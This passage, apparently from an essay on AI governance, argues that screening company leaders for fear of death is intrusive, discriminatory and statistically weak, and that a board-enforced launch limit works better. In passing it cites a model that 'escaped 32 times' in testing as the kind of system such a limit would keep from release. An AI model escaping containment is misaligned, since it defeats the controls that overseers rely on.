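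Keeping leaders who are unusually afraid of death away from these decisions would have drawbacks. To identify them, a company could require its leaders to disclose their diagnoses or answer a death-anxiety questionnaire. But people have a strong interest in keeping their medical records private, and a leader who expected to lose authority after a diagnosis might avoid seeing a doctor. Such screening would also invite discrimination against older people. American law generally protects employees aged 40 and over from age discrimination, and restricts employers' questions about health to matters related to the job.

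Screening would also work badly. Suppose that fear of death makes one leader in ten dangerously hasty, and that a questionnaire correctly classifies 70% of the hasty leaders and 70% of the others. Out of 100 leaders, it would flag 7 of the 10 hasty ones and 27 of the other 90, so about four in five of the flagged leaders wouldn't be hasty. Even 70% accuracy is a generous assumption, because nobody has shown that such a questionnaire predicts decisions about AI at all. Leaders would also know which answers to give.

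A launch limit avoids these problems because it applies to a decision the board can see rather than to a leader's state of mind. David's company can refuse to launch a model that escaped 32 times, and it doesn't have to accuse him of anything. The same rule would stop a healthy 35-year-old chief executive who wanted to launch for the money, and it would allow a frightened one to launch a model that had passed.
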